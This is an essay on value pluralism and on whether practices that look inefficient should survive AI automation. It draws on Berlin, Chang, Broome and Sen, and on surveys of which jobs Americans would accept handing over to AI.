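# Value pluralism and AI: whether a society can be good without being optimised, and who decides which inefficiencies to keep

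## What counts as inefficient, and what value pluralism claims

Value pluralism is the view in moral and political philosophy that there are several basic values, none reducible to another or to one master value. Liberty, equality, knowledge and mercy are common candidates. Economists, managers and engineers tend to compare practices on one measure, most often cost or output, but a practice that does badly on that measure may serve a value the measure leaves out. An apparent inefficiency is a practice that, by the measure usually applied, takes more time, money or labour than an available alternative. A jury that takes four days to reach a verdict is an example, because a judge with a checklist would be faster.

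Artificial intelligence makes many such practices easier to replace at once. A society that once decided trade by trade or office by office which ones to keep may now have to decide about many of them together.

### Efficient at what?

The word "efficiency" came to economics from physics and engineering. An engine turns heat into motion, and only some of that motion does work that anybody wants. *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off* (Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to health systems. It defines efficiency as the ratio of output to input, counting only "sought outputs", so somebody has to decide which outputs those are. A factory's owner may count widgets per dollar. If the workers also want something else from the factory, they will disagree with the owner about how efficient it is, even if both calculate correctly.

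The economist Julian Le Grand had made the general point two decades earlier in *Equity versus efficiency* (1990), which took up the common belief that welfare policy has to trade fairness against efficiency. Hoberg and Baumgärtner (2014), in *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies*, report his objection that people want fairness for itself but efficiency as a means to something else, so anyone who speaks of a trade-off between them has to say what that something else is. Calling a practice inefficient likewise assumes a purpose for the practice.

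A health system might aim for the greatest total gain in health, the fairest distribution of health, or some balance between them, and it can pursue any of these aims efficiently or wastefully. Reidpath and colleagues argue that people who set "equity" against "efficiency" have assumed, without saying so, that the real aim is total health gain, which makes fairness look like a problem.

Staveren notes that most economists regard efficiency as value-neutral, defining it as getting the most market output from given resources. The ratio may well be neutral, but the choice to count market output is not. Elizabeth Popp Berman, a historian of economic policy-making, presumably means this when she writes that efficiency "is a value of its own", a line that William Janeway quotes with approval in Project Syndicate's *False Economies*. Her line contradicts Le Grand if taken literally, but as a remark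 about how governments work it fits his view rather well, because low cost or market output becomes the goal by default when nobody states one.

If efficiency depends on the goal, as Le Grand argues, anyone can defend any practice by inventing a goal for it, for example by claiming that queues exist to teach patience. Someone defending a slower practice therefore still has to name a good that people care about, and show that the faster alternative delivers less of it. Speed bumps outside a school easily meet this requirement, and cooking probably does too. *System Error*, a 2021 book that Time excerpted, contrasts cooking with Soylent, a meal-replacement powder created by an engineer who found eating inconvenient. The powder may well supply nutrition for the least money and time, but for most people a meal is also a pleasure, an occasion for company and a part of their culture.

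### A worked example and three tests

Suppose a service costs 30 when a person provides it and 10 when a machine does. A customer, Anna, values the person's service at 45 and the machine's at 20. Switching to the machine would save 20 in cost but lose 25 in value, so the surplus (value minus cost) would fall from 15 to 10. The person is therefore the inefficient option only if we ignore how much Anna values each service.

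The choice of measure matters even here, because the machine does better on the engineer's ratio, with a value per unit of cost of 2 compared with 1.5 for the person. That ratio is a sensible guide when money is short and the service can reach more people. For example, a clinic with a budget of 30 could treat one patient like Anna in person, for a value of 45, or three by machine, for a value of 60. Surplus is the better guide when Anna wants the service once and can pay for it, but the four numbers don't show which of these situations she is in.

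A second customer, Ben, values the personal service at 32 and the machine version at 20. Each customer pays exactly what the service costs, and the provider can run only one version.

| | In person (cost 30) | By machine (cost 10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 − 30 = 15 | 20 − 10 = 10 | −5 |
| Ben | 32 − 30 = 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 | +8 |
| Both together | 17 | 20 | +3 |

Should the provider switch to the machine? Economists have three standard ways to answer.

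A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The switch is not one, because Anna loses 5. Very few large changes qualify, and the standard takes no account of who is rich and who is poor. In his Project Syndicate essay, Janeway points out that taxing the richest 0.01 per cent to fund Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, violates the standard just as much as cutting Social Security to fund tax cuts for the rich. People can also object to a change that is a Pareto improvement. In a later book chapter that reuses his old title, Le Grand gives the example of an anti-smoking programme that lengthens life in every group but does most for the better-off, which widens the gap between groups.

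The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is easier to meet. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Ben could pay Anna 5 and keep 3, so the switch passes. Janeway replies that what matters to the losers is whether the winners actually pay. Tibor Scitovsky found that in some cases the winners could compensate the losers for a change, and the losers could then compensate the winners for reversing it, so each arrangement counts as better than the other.

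A social welfare function is a rule that combines how well each person fares into one ranking of outcomes for society. In the classic version, from Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, the best allocation is the one with the greatest sum of individual utilities, as HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts. Because a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, that rule can favour redistribution. Suppose Anna is poor and the rule counts each unit she gains or loses double. The switch now scores 8 − 10 = −2, so under this rule the provider should keep the person.

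Dufour (2008) describes two styles of economics that differ on this point. "Distribution-free" analysis separates the creation of wealth from its distribution and studies only its creation, while "distribution-sensitive" analysis compares and weights the welfare of different people. Somebody chose to give Anna double weight; it didn't come from market data. Counting everyone's money equally is also a choice, although people seldom see it as one.

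If the provider can run both versions at no extra cost, Anna keeps her 15, Ben gets his 10, and the total rises to 25. Offering the machine alongside the person is then a Pareto improvement on the original service, but replacing the person is not.

### Berlin's pluralism

The argument so far doesn't require value pluralism. Anna's 45 is one number on one scale, so a monist, who believes in a single ultimate value, could use it to justify keeping the personal service. Bentham was a monist who held that only aggregate happiness was good in itself, and that everything else was good so far as it contributed to happiness. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, grants that monism is simpler, because much of the hard work is over once a monist has identified the master value. The worry is that monism is too simple to capture the complexity of ethical life.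 Pluralists, in turn, must explain how distinct basic values relate to each other and how anyone compares them.

Isaiah Berlin is the philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, though an essay in the New York Review of Books observes that he never stated the theory in complete or canonical form. Perhaps its best-known version is in *On the pursuit of the ideal* (Berlin, 1988), an address he gave at a prize ceremony in Turin. In a passage that Philocrites reproduces, Berlin says that a perfect whole in which all good things coexist is both unattainable and "conceptually incoherent". More wealth and better machines would bring a perfect society nearer if it were merely out of reach, but if some goods exclude each other by their nature, no amount of engineering will combine them, and "every choice may entail an irreparable loss".

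Schneiderman (2014) reprints some of Berlin's examples. Justice is not fully compatible with mercy. A person who learns that she has an incurable disease gains knowledge, but it makes her neither happier nor freer. Spontaneity and creative imagination are hard to reconcile with planning, organisation and "careful and responsible calculation". This last example is the closest to the subject of efficiency, and Berlin counts careful planning as a good too. People who live entirely by impulse also miss something.

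Berlin insisted that his pluralism was not relativism, the view that values hold only for the people or cultures that have them. His last essay, *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), mocked the idea that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like taking milk in one's coffee. In the longer excerpt in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he added that the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human is finite, whether "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, likewise writes that pluralists, unlike relativists, hold that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

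First Things' *The One and the Many* objects, fairly, that if people must simply choose among several "true" moralities, calling them all true seems to mean only "true for you" and "true for me". A finite list of values doesn't answer this by itself, since it excludes the camps but still leaves the choice between justice and mercy open. The better answer is probably Berlin's recurring point that such choices involve real loss. A judge who rightly chooses justice has still failed to show mercy, which was worth something in that case by her own standards as well as the defendant's, so she has a reason for regret that a relativist would struggle to explain.

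Pluralists can still talk about waste. Hoberg and Baumgärtner define a "value-efficient" state as one in which nobody can advance one value without setting back another. Any other state is wasteful by everyone's standards, and the definition doesn't require an exchange rate between the values. They also show that when there are three or more values, a rise in two of them is no evidence that the old arrangement was wasteful, because a third may have fallen as a result. This matters when reading about a successful automation project. *System Error* gives the example of a car that automatically fines its driver for speeding. Safety improves and the police presumably have more time for other work, but the driver loses privacy, and with it the freedom to decide that a trip to the hospital is urgent enough to justify speeding.

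Value-efficiency gives no basis for choosing among the states that pass. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, show the same limit in machine learning. An engineer can plot the models that can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, but which of them is best depends on the problem and on how people weigh fairness against accuracy. Reidpath and colleagues would have health planners combine health gain and fairness on a common metric. A pluralist will ask where the metric comes from, and whether some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale.

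### One divided person, and many who disagree

People use "pluralism" both for conflict among one person's values and for conflict between people. The two kinds of conflict create different problems for anyone who has to specify a machine's target, the quantity its makers build or train it to increase.

Watson and colleagues, following Berlin, hold that values clash mainly within individuals, who want incompatible things for themselves. For example, a patient may want both the truth about her illness and peace of mind, and hospital software has to decide how much to tell her. Collecting more data about her wishes may only confirm that she wants both. She may have no settled weighting of the two for the software to discover, at least until she has made the choice herself.

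The American political philosopher John Rawls was concerned with disagreement between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains his idea of reasonable pluralism, which is that some deep and lasting disputes about how to live come from people reasoning normally under fairly good conditions, rather than from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest. Rawls attributed these disputes to "the burdens of judgment", ordinary obstacles such as conflicting evidence and different experience of life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he treated the resulting diversity of worldviews as effectively permanent in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

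In a dispute of this sort, each person may know exactly what she wants, but the designer lacks a rule for combining people's rankings and a reason why those who lose under the rule should accept it. Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi proved their theorems about the first problem, how to combine the rankings.

Each kind of conflict can occur without the other. In a town of convinced utilitarians and convinced libertarians, people disagree with each other but may feel no inner conflict. A family may agree that a grandmother's safety and independence both matter and still have no idea which to put first. Rawls could also be right even if Berlin is wrong, because if there were a single master value, people could still argue forever about what it is.

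The remedies also differ. Personal settings sometimes resolve a disagreement between people, as when one patient sets the software to tell her everything and another sets it to tell her little. These settings don't help a patient who wants both. They also don't help when a single decision binds everyone, as with a speed limit or how a court decides sentences, because some people must then accept a decision they disagree with.

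### Dogmatism and scepticism about technology

Watson and colleagues find two opposed narratives in public argument about AI. Sociotechnical dogmatism one-sidedly stresses the power of new technology to bring growth and progress. On this view, society's inefficiencies are problems for better technology to remove, and attempts to slow technology are misguided in the long run. Their example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Sociotechnical scepticism dwells on the harm that technology does and the injustices it deepens. One example is the critic Evgeny Morozov's attack on "solutionism", the impulse to regard all human affairs as ripe for optimisation. Both narratives are ideal types, and few people hold either in full.

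Borrowing from the philosopher John Danaher, Watson and colleagues break dogmatism into four premises: we can assemble the relevant facts; there are values by which to judge them; the judgement is positive on balance; and technology plays a crucial part in making it positive. The strongest sceptics reject even the first two premises. A pluralist of Berlin's kind accepts both but scrutinises the third. She can accept a technology that serves one value and does little harm to the others, and dogmatists have good examples, such as the machine learning that helped speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. But when a technology lengthens lives and reduces privacy, judging it on balance requires giving each effect a weight, and dogmatists tend not to state the weights they use.

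Watson and colleagues recommend a third attitude, sociotechnical pragmatism. Its adherents compare each system with what it would actually replace, which is usually a bureaucracy and seldom a wise and patient person, and they leave the choice of ends to democratic deliberation. This seems like sound advice for most decisions. But Watson and colleagues also say that, in pragmatist terms, it is nonsensical to oppose the use of AI "on principle", and a pluralist may disagree. Someone who believes that a defendant has a right to a human judge would object to a machine judge even given evidence that it sentences well. Hoberg and Baumgärtner's definition of a value also excludes her belief, because it covers states of affairs but not rules or procedures. They note, however, that the economist Amartya Sen would count the way an outcome came about as part of the outcome.

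## Choosing between values that share no scale

Optimising means finding the best option. This requires a ranking in which, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good, but it doesn't require a common unit. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that we may have no unit for the enjoyment of television or of falling in love, yet we wouldn't struggle to choose between them. Incommensurable values can therefore allow a ranking even without a common unit. The difficulty arises when neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

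Many philosophers also call such options incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". It is clearer to call these options unranked and keep "incommensurable" for values without a common scale.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a town can afford only one of two ways to teach its children. A school with human teachers would take 600 pupils and give each of them 20 hours a week with a teacher. An AI tutoring scheme would take 2,000 pupils and give each of them two hours. By cost per pupil the school is an apparent inefficiency, at more than three times the scheme's figure. After long thought a councillor, Maya, concludes that neither option is better. She might infer that they are equally good and toss a coin. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that this kind of inference can fail.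 Applied to the town, his argument has five steps:

1. The school is neither better nor worse than the scheme.
2. An improved scheme, which takes 2,040 pupils and is otherwise the same, is better than the original scheme.
3. The improved scheme is not better than the school.
4. If the school and the original scheme were equally good, anything better than the scheme would also be better than the school. By steps 2 and 3 the improved scheme is better than one and not the other, so they are not equally good.
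5. The school is therefore not better than the scheme, not worse, and not equal to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Raz's own example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice, though it would if the two careers had been exactly equal in value. Ruth Chang later named this the small-improvement argument. A large improvement could still settle the choice, and Maya might well choose a scheme that took 20,000 pupils.

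One objection is that Maya may not know enough. If she knew how much the children would learn, she might see that the school was slightly better all along, by a margin that 40 extra places couldn't close. Step 1 would then be false. Chang answers with a case where the chooser knows everything relevant. Someone who has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about taste, may find neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie needn't be tastier than the sorbet. Chang's answer works for desserts because the eater is the authority on what tastes good to her. Nobody is that kind of authority on schools, so ignorance probably explains some of officials' hard choices, and better evidence should reduce their number.

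A sense of loss is also weak evidence that two values can't be ranked. James Griffin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that a person who clearly prefers vanilla to chocolate may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace it. Similarly, a judge may regret withholding mercy even if she ranked justice first.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about how they compare overall. In his view, Maya can still choose reasonably between the school and the scheme, because she has good reasons for each, and her reasons for either option are enough to justify choosing it.

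Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She imagines a series of schools, each slightly worse than the one before, that ends with a school so bad that the tutoring scheme is clearly better. The last school is therefore comparable with the scheme, and one small difference in quality surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable. So the original school must also be comparable with the scheme, and since it is not better, worse or equal, the two are on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the old puzzle of the heap. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but taking away enough of them does. If "comparable" is vague in the way that "heap" is, many harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. Chang had anticipated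 this danger, but the objection seems serious to me.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains all such cases. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he treats a vague word as a set of precise versions, or "sharpenings", and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them. One sharpening of "better" might value a weekly hour with a teacher at 60 extra places, and another at 100. Both versions of the scheme beat the school at 60, but the school beats both at 100. The improved scheme beats the original at any figure. So the school is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than either scheme, as the small-improvement argument requires, and we don't need a new relation to explain why.

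Broome once rested this view on a general rule, the "collapsing principle", which says roughly that if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unsettled whether B is better than A, then B is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely large when he compares it with Ireland, but definitely not large when he compares it with China. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, and relies more on the idea that the case for an option strengthens gradually. As the scheme expands, it is better than the school on more and more sharpenings, and a verdict of "neither better nor worse" doesn't reflect that change.

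Chang replies in the same volume that people can settle a vague question by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, they can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to discuss. But if a teacher decrees that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another child's very different one, it is still an open question which is more beautiful. That seems right, and it would be equally odd for Maya to settle her problem by redefining "better". Chang's argument may be weaker against Broome's idea that comparisons hold to a greater or lesser degree.

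These disagreements affect what a designer could build. On Broome's account, a program might store a range of sharpenings and reject any option that loses on all of them. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that parity can't be represented in a similar way, by giving each option a range of scores and treating overlapping ranges as parity. A single score per option doesn't describe the values accurately on any of the three accounts.

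### Optimal and maximal options

People often have to act before they have finished judging. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability" and, because of it, separates two standards for a good choice. An optimal option is at least as good as every other. *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Sen's theory, defines a maximal option as one that no other available option is strictly better than. Every optimal option is maximal, but when some options are unranked, a maximal option may not be optimal.

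Suppose that one arrangement is better than another only if it does at least as well on both values and better on one.

| Arrangement | Pupils | Weekly hours with a teacher | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 600 | 20 | None |
| Original scheme | 2,000 | 2 | Improved scheme |
| Improved scheme | 2,040 | 2 | None |
| Badly run school | 500 | 15 | School |

The school and the improved scheme are both maximal, meaning that no available alternative is better. Both are also what Hoberg and Baumgärtner call value-efficient. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other, so the town has no best arrangement. The same reasoning applies if the rows are whole societies and the columns are liberty and equality. A society can be maximal even though no optimum exists.

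Maximality differs from satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough even when a better one is available.

However, the test in the table is too permissive, because it would count a school for a single pupil with 21 hours of teaching as unbeaten by a scheme for two million. Hardly any pluralist believes that. Most would probably accept that an hour with a teacher is worth between, say, 20 and 500 places. The ordinary school then beats the one-pupil school at every figure in the range, while the ordinary school and the improved scheme both remain maximal. How much pluralism matters in practice depends on how wide these ranges are. If informed people would narrow this range to between 75 and 85, optimising at 80 would lose very little.

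Sen holds in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning can be complete without identifying an optimum. Chang would ask for more than maximality, which requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option, because she thinks a choice can be rational only if some positive relation, such as parity, holds between the options. Parity also causes a problem for the usual definition of a Pareto improvement, in which someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Hedden argues that if options can be on a par, this definition can rank outcomes in a circle, each better than the next. Requiring everyone else to be at least as well off as before avoids the problem.

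### The money pump

If Maya may choose either of two unranked options, a series of permissible choices can leave her town worse off. Suppose the town starts with the improved scheme. It switches to the school, which is not worse. A year later it switches to the original scheme, which is not worse than the school. It then pays a fee to upgrade to the improved scheme, which is better than the original. The town is back where it started, minus the fee, and could repeat the cycle. Critics conclude that a rational agent needs a complete ranking.

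Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constant switching is close to not choosing at all. A school that closes after a year provides few of the goods that made it worth choosing, and the same goes for a career abandoned that quickly. But this doesn't help with choices that are easy to reverse, such as a software setting. Chang replies that people can create reasons by committing themselves. Once the town has committed itself to its school, it has a new reason to keep it. Broome agrees that this sometimes happens, but points out that people also choose without committing to anything.

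Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that each preference is permissible alone but that the combination is not, because it forms a cycle. Broome answers that cycles are usually forbidden because they lead to outcomes like this one, so Rabinowicz needs an independent reason to forbid them. Broome can explain the case more neatly by treating the comparison as vague. If an hour with a teacher is worth fewer than 80 places, the town was wrong to leave the improved scheme for the school. If it is worth more than about 78, the town was wrong to leave the school for the original scheme. Whatever the figure, at least one of the switches was a mistake, even though nobody may be able to say which.

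Broome allows that the town may come to regret its school and accept the original scheme as the only way out. In earlier work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that ending up worse off than you could have been is not irrational in itself, provided you disown the earlier choice.

A town that records its decisions can protect itself more simply. It can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up, unless the new option is clearly better than what it has now. This rule blocks the switch from the school to the original scheme without using weights. It makes the right choice depend on past choices, so two towns with the same options might properly choose differently. I think that drawback is tolerable, and less serious than pretending to rank everything.

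### Hidden weights in machines

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies incommensurability to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be ranked. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin was right about values, no such function can represent them completely. His example is a system that moderates online content and has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Engineers usually give each aim a weight and add up the results. Spizzirri argues that this suppresses a real conflict, because there are no correct weights.

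Engineers can instead keep a list of the policies that no other policy beats. He calls this a real improvement but says it only postpones the problem, because the system must follow one policy when it acts. That policy can be selected only by an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human judgement on each decision, and human judgement on each decision is impractical at scale.

His description seems accurate, but his conclusion is too strong. He says that arbitrary tie-breaking abandons the claim to alignment, but by Sen's standard any maximal policy is a justified choice. A human official also has to weigh, pick or ask someone. Pluralism by itself also doesn't entail that there are no correct weights, since two distinct values might still be comparable, and Broome's view allows some weights while excluding others. Machines differ from officials mainly in how often they repeat a choice.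 Maya's arbitrary pick affects one town, while a widely used system that breaks every tie the same way could close the schools in every town that uses it.

Goodman argues that training a machine learning model requires an objective function, which reduces success to a single number and so rules out parity. He concludes that only people can commit themselves to one conception of, say, fairness. He is right about standard training. But a program can also compute the set of maximal options and show it to somebody, though the mathematics doesn't determine who that should be.

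### Whether choices already imply weights

An economist may reply that Maya has weights whether she admits it or not. If she keeps the school, she gives up 1,440 places for 18 more hours a week per pupil, so she must value each of those hours at 80 places or more.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only a lower limit, and it assumes that Maya chose the school because she thought it at least as good as the scheme. Goodman points out that if options can be on a par, a choice between them doesn't reveal a ranking. If Maya had been just as ready to choose the scheme, the figure of 80 would describe what she did but would be little evidence of what she values.

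Sometimes no fixed exchange rate between places and hours can explain a choice. Suppose she picks a mixed school with 1,000 pupils and eight hours each, which none of the other arrangements beats on both values. It beats the ordinary school only if an hour is worth fewer than 34 places, and the improved scheme only if an hour is worth more than 173. A more complicated formula, such as one that rewards balance, could reproduce her choice, but the economist would be fitting it to a choice she had already made.

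Raz gives a different reason to distrust implied prices. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On his account, they are refusing to compare companionship with money, not judging it to be worth more than the sum offered, and this refusal is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. It may well do so, but many people care about the convention of marriage.

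The economist's argument is much stronger when one body makes many similar decisions. Suppose a ministry gives up 100 school places in the north to keep one weekly hour with a teacher, and gives up one weekly hour in the south to gain 60 places. If the regions are the same size, reversing both decisions would leave total teaching hours unchanged and give 40 more children a place. Each decision is defensible alone, but together they are wasteful by the ministry's own values. Applying any single exchange rate between places and hours would have prevented this, so the example supports consistency but doesn't show which rate is right. It also assumes that an hour matters equally in both regions, and if northern families care more about having teachers, the difference may not be wasteful.

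### Looking for a better option first

Before deciding how much of one value to give up for another, people can check whether their options are as fixed as they look. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Their claims seem to conflict completely until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni use the term "value refinement" for this process of distinguishing more finely between versions of an option and working out what one values in each.

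Their basic theorem rests on the idea that someone who chooses a loosely described option accepts the average value of its versions. If two equally likely versions are worth 8 and 12 to her, the loose option is worth 10, but if she can tell them apart and choose between them, she can have 12. If thinking takes effort, she should keep refining her options only while the expected gain is worth that effort.

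They then extend the idea to conflicting values. Under a stated condition, refinement has a nonzero chance of revealing an option that is at least as good as the others on every value and better on at least one. Such an option wins however the values are weighted, so nobody needs to choose the weights. In Maya's case, it would have to be a version of the tutoring scheme that gives pupils at least the school's 20 hours and reaches at least as many children as any other version.

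The condition is that she already gives some chance to a range of outcomes in which such an option exists. This may be a mild condition, as London and Mohseni believe, but it comes close to assuming the result. "Positive probability" could also mean one in a million. They acknowledge that refinement may add options without resolving the conflict. The theorem is a good reason to search before making a sacrifice, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. A judge may find a sentence that is both more just and more merciful than those she first considered, but no sentence can be both the full penalty and a pardon.

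## When people prefer a human to a cheaper machine

Customers decide whether many slow or costly practices survive, and they don't need to rank any values to do it. If enough parents will pay for a human tutor, human tutors stay in business. In the earlier example, Anna's preference for a person was strong enough to justify the extra cost, so selling her the more expensive service wasted nothing. She doesn't have to explain her preference to anyone. She may like the conversation, distrust software, or enjoy being waited on.

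People's preference for a human is the simplest defence of an apparent inefficiency, and most economists would accept it. But this defence holds only if purchases reflect what the people affected want, and often they don't.

### When a purchase is a poor guide

The person who pays for a service is often not the person who uses it, so the choice between a human and a machine can be good evidence of what the buyer prefers but poor evidence of what the user prefers. A care home's owner, for example, decides whether a nurse or a machine will help the residents wash. The owner is sure of the savings from a machine and has little to fear from the residents' displeasure, since few of them can easily move. Conversely, a daughter might pay for a human carer because a machine would make her feel guilty, even though her father would find the machine less embarrassing.

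Purchases also depend on how much money people have. Suppose a poorer customer would get as much from the personal service as Anna does, but after rent can spare only 25 of the 30 it costs. She takes the machine, and her purchase looks the same as that of someone who doesn't care whether a person serves them. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* suggests that human creative effort is becoming an "artisanal good", as handmade furniture did after the Industrial Revolution. Few people mind that factory tables replaced handmade ones in most homes, but people might mind if only the rich could afford a human therapist. An economist can fairly reply that poor people should get money rather than therapists, because they may have more urgent uses for it, but this is less persuasive if they don't get the money either.

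A human service can also disappear while many people would still pay for it. Most human services have fixed costs, which the earlier example left out. Suppose a ticket office costs 3,000 a week to keep open, plus 10 for each customer. It has 300 customers a week, who each value its help at 25. It breaks even by charging them 20, which leaves each a surplus of 5. A machine then offers 200 of them a surplus of 6, so they switch to it. The office would have to charge the remaining 100 customers 40 each, which is more than its help is worth to them, so it closes. If the machine is useless to those 100, perhaps because they can't read the screen, they lose 500 between them, while the other customers gain 200. The total surplus falls by 300, even though everyone made a sensible choice.

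The closure would be a gain if the numbers were slightly different. If the machine gave each of the 200 a surplus of 8, they would gain 600 in total and could compensate the others. So a closure doesn't show that customers had stopped caring about the office, or that the office deserved saving. If its staff could have told the two groups apart, the office might have survived by charging the 200 just under 19 and the others a little over 22.

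### Which jobs Americans would hand over

Surveys can record preferences that sales don't show, including those of people who can't pay. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate two reasons for resisting automation. Performance-based concerns are about what machines can do and should fade as machines improve, while principle-based objections would remain even if a machine did the job perfectly.

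The two Harvard Business School researchers surveyed 2,357 American adults and collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation. Participants judged each occupation twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a human. That left 42 per cent without public support for automation. Friis and Riley classify only 12 per cent of occupations as off-limits because people find their automation morally repugnant. For the remaining 30 per cent or so, participants withheld their support but didn't object that strongly.

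To find the repugnant cases, Friis and Riley used a scale from 1 to 7 that measures whether people think using AI in a job is inherently wrong, whatever its benefits. These were the highest and lowest scores:

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
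| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) adds funeral directors and artists to the repugnant group. It also lists nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs for which better technology didn't persuade people to accept AI. Bakers are a surprising case. Some participants may have thought that a person should make bread, while others may have doubted that a machine would bake better.

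Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance, but their percentages allow a less confident reading. The public at first withheld support in 70 per cent of occupations. Support rose by 28 points with the imagined AI, which is only two-fifths of that 70. The conclusion could still be right, because resistance may have weakened in many of the other occupations without turning into support. But a company that expects a better product to win public acceptance automatically is probably too optimistic.

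The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes jobs in which people's acceptance of AI does not match its technical ability. People object to AI doing parts of the work of school psychologists and fraud examiners, even though it is technically well suited to them. They would accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than the technology can yet provide. Objections weaken a great deal when AI assists a worker instead of replacing one. According to the SUFE Academic Newsletter's article, about 94 per cent of respondents favoured such assistance with current AI.

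Two features of the survey limit what it can justify. Participants weren't asked about automating their own jobs, and Riley says people may be less comfortable once automation begins. The occupations people resisted automating also tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionate numbers of White and female workers. A government that protected whichever jobs the public wanted to keep human would therefore help many therapists and few file clerks. The public may still be right about therapy, but this pattern is a reason to ask how much its view depends on the work and how much on the standing of the people who do it.

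### Objections that better performance doesn't remove

People can dislike a use of AI for reasons other than poor performance. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 589 Americans about 100 uses. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable, at 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least acceptable, at 1.31.

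The five qualities together predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent, so people care about more than those two. For uses by organisations, perceived benefit wasn't a statistically significant predictor once the other four qualities were included.

The figure of 91.4 per cent probably makes the theory look better than it is, because someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent, which is still a lot for five tick-boxes. This suggests that people who disagree about a use often see similar things in it but weigh them differently.

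Some people's objections are moral in a stricter sense. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, first examines moral language in American news headlines. The sample was 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, according to the team's summary, which is quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title. The level of moral language in headlines about AI was comparable to that in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, and it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

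The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed AI outright ranged from 6 to 44 per cent. Most of these opponents said they wouldn't change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers also tested behaviour by inviting earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42 per cent less.

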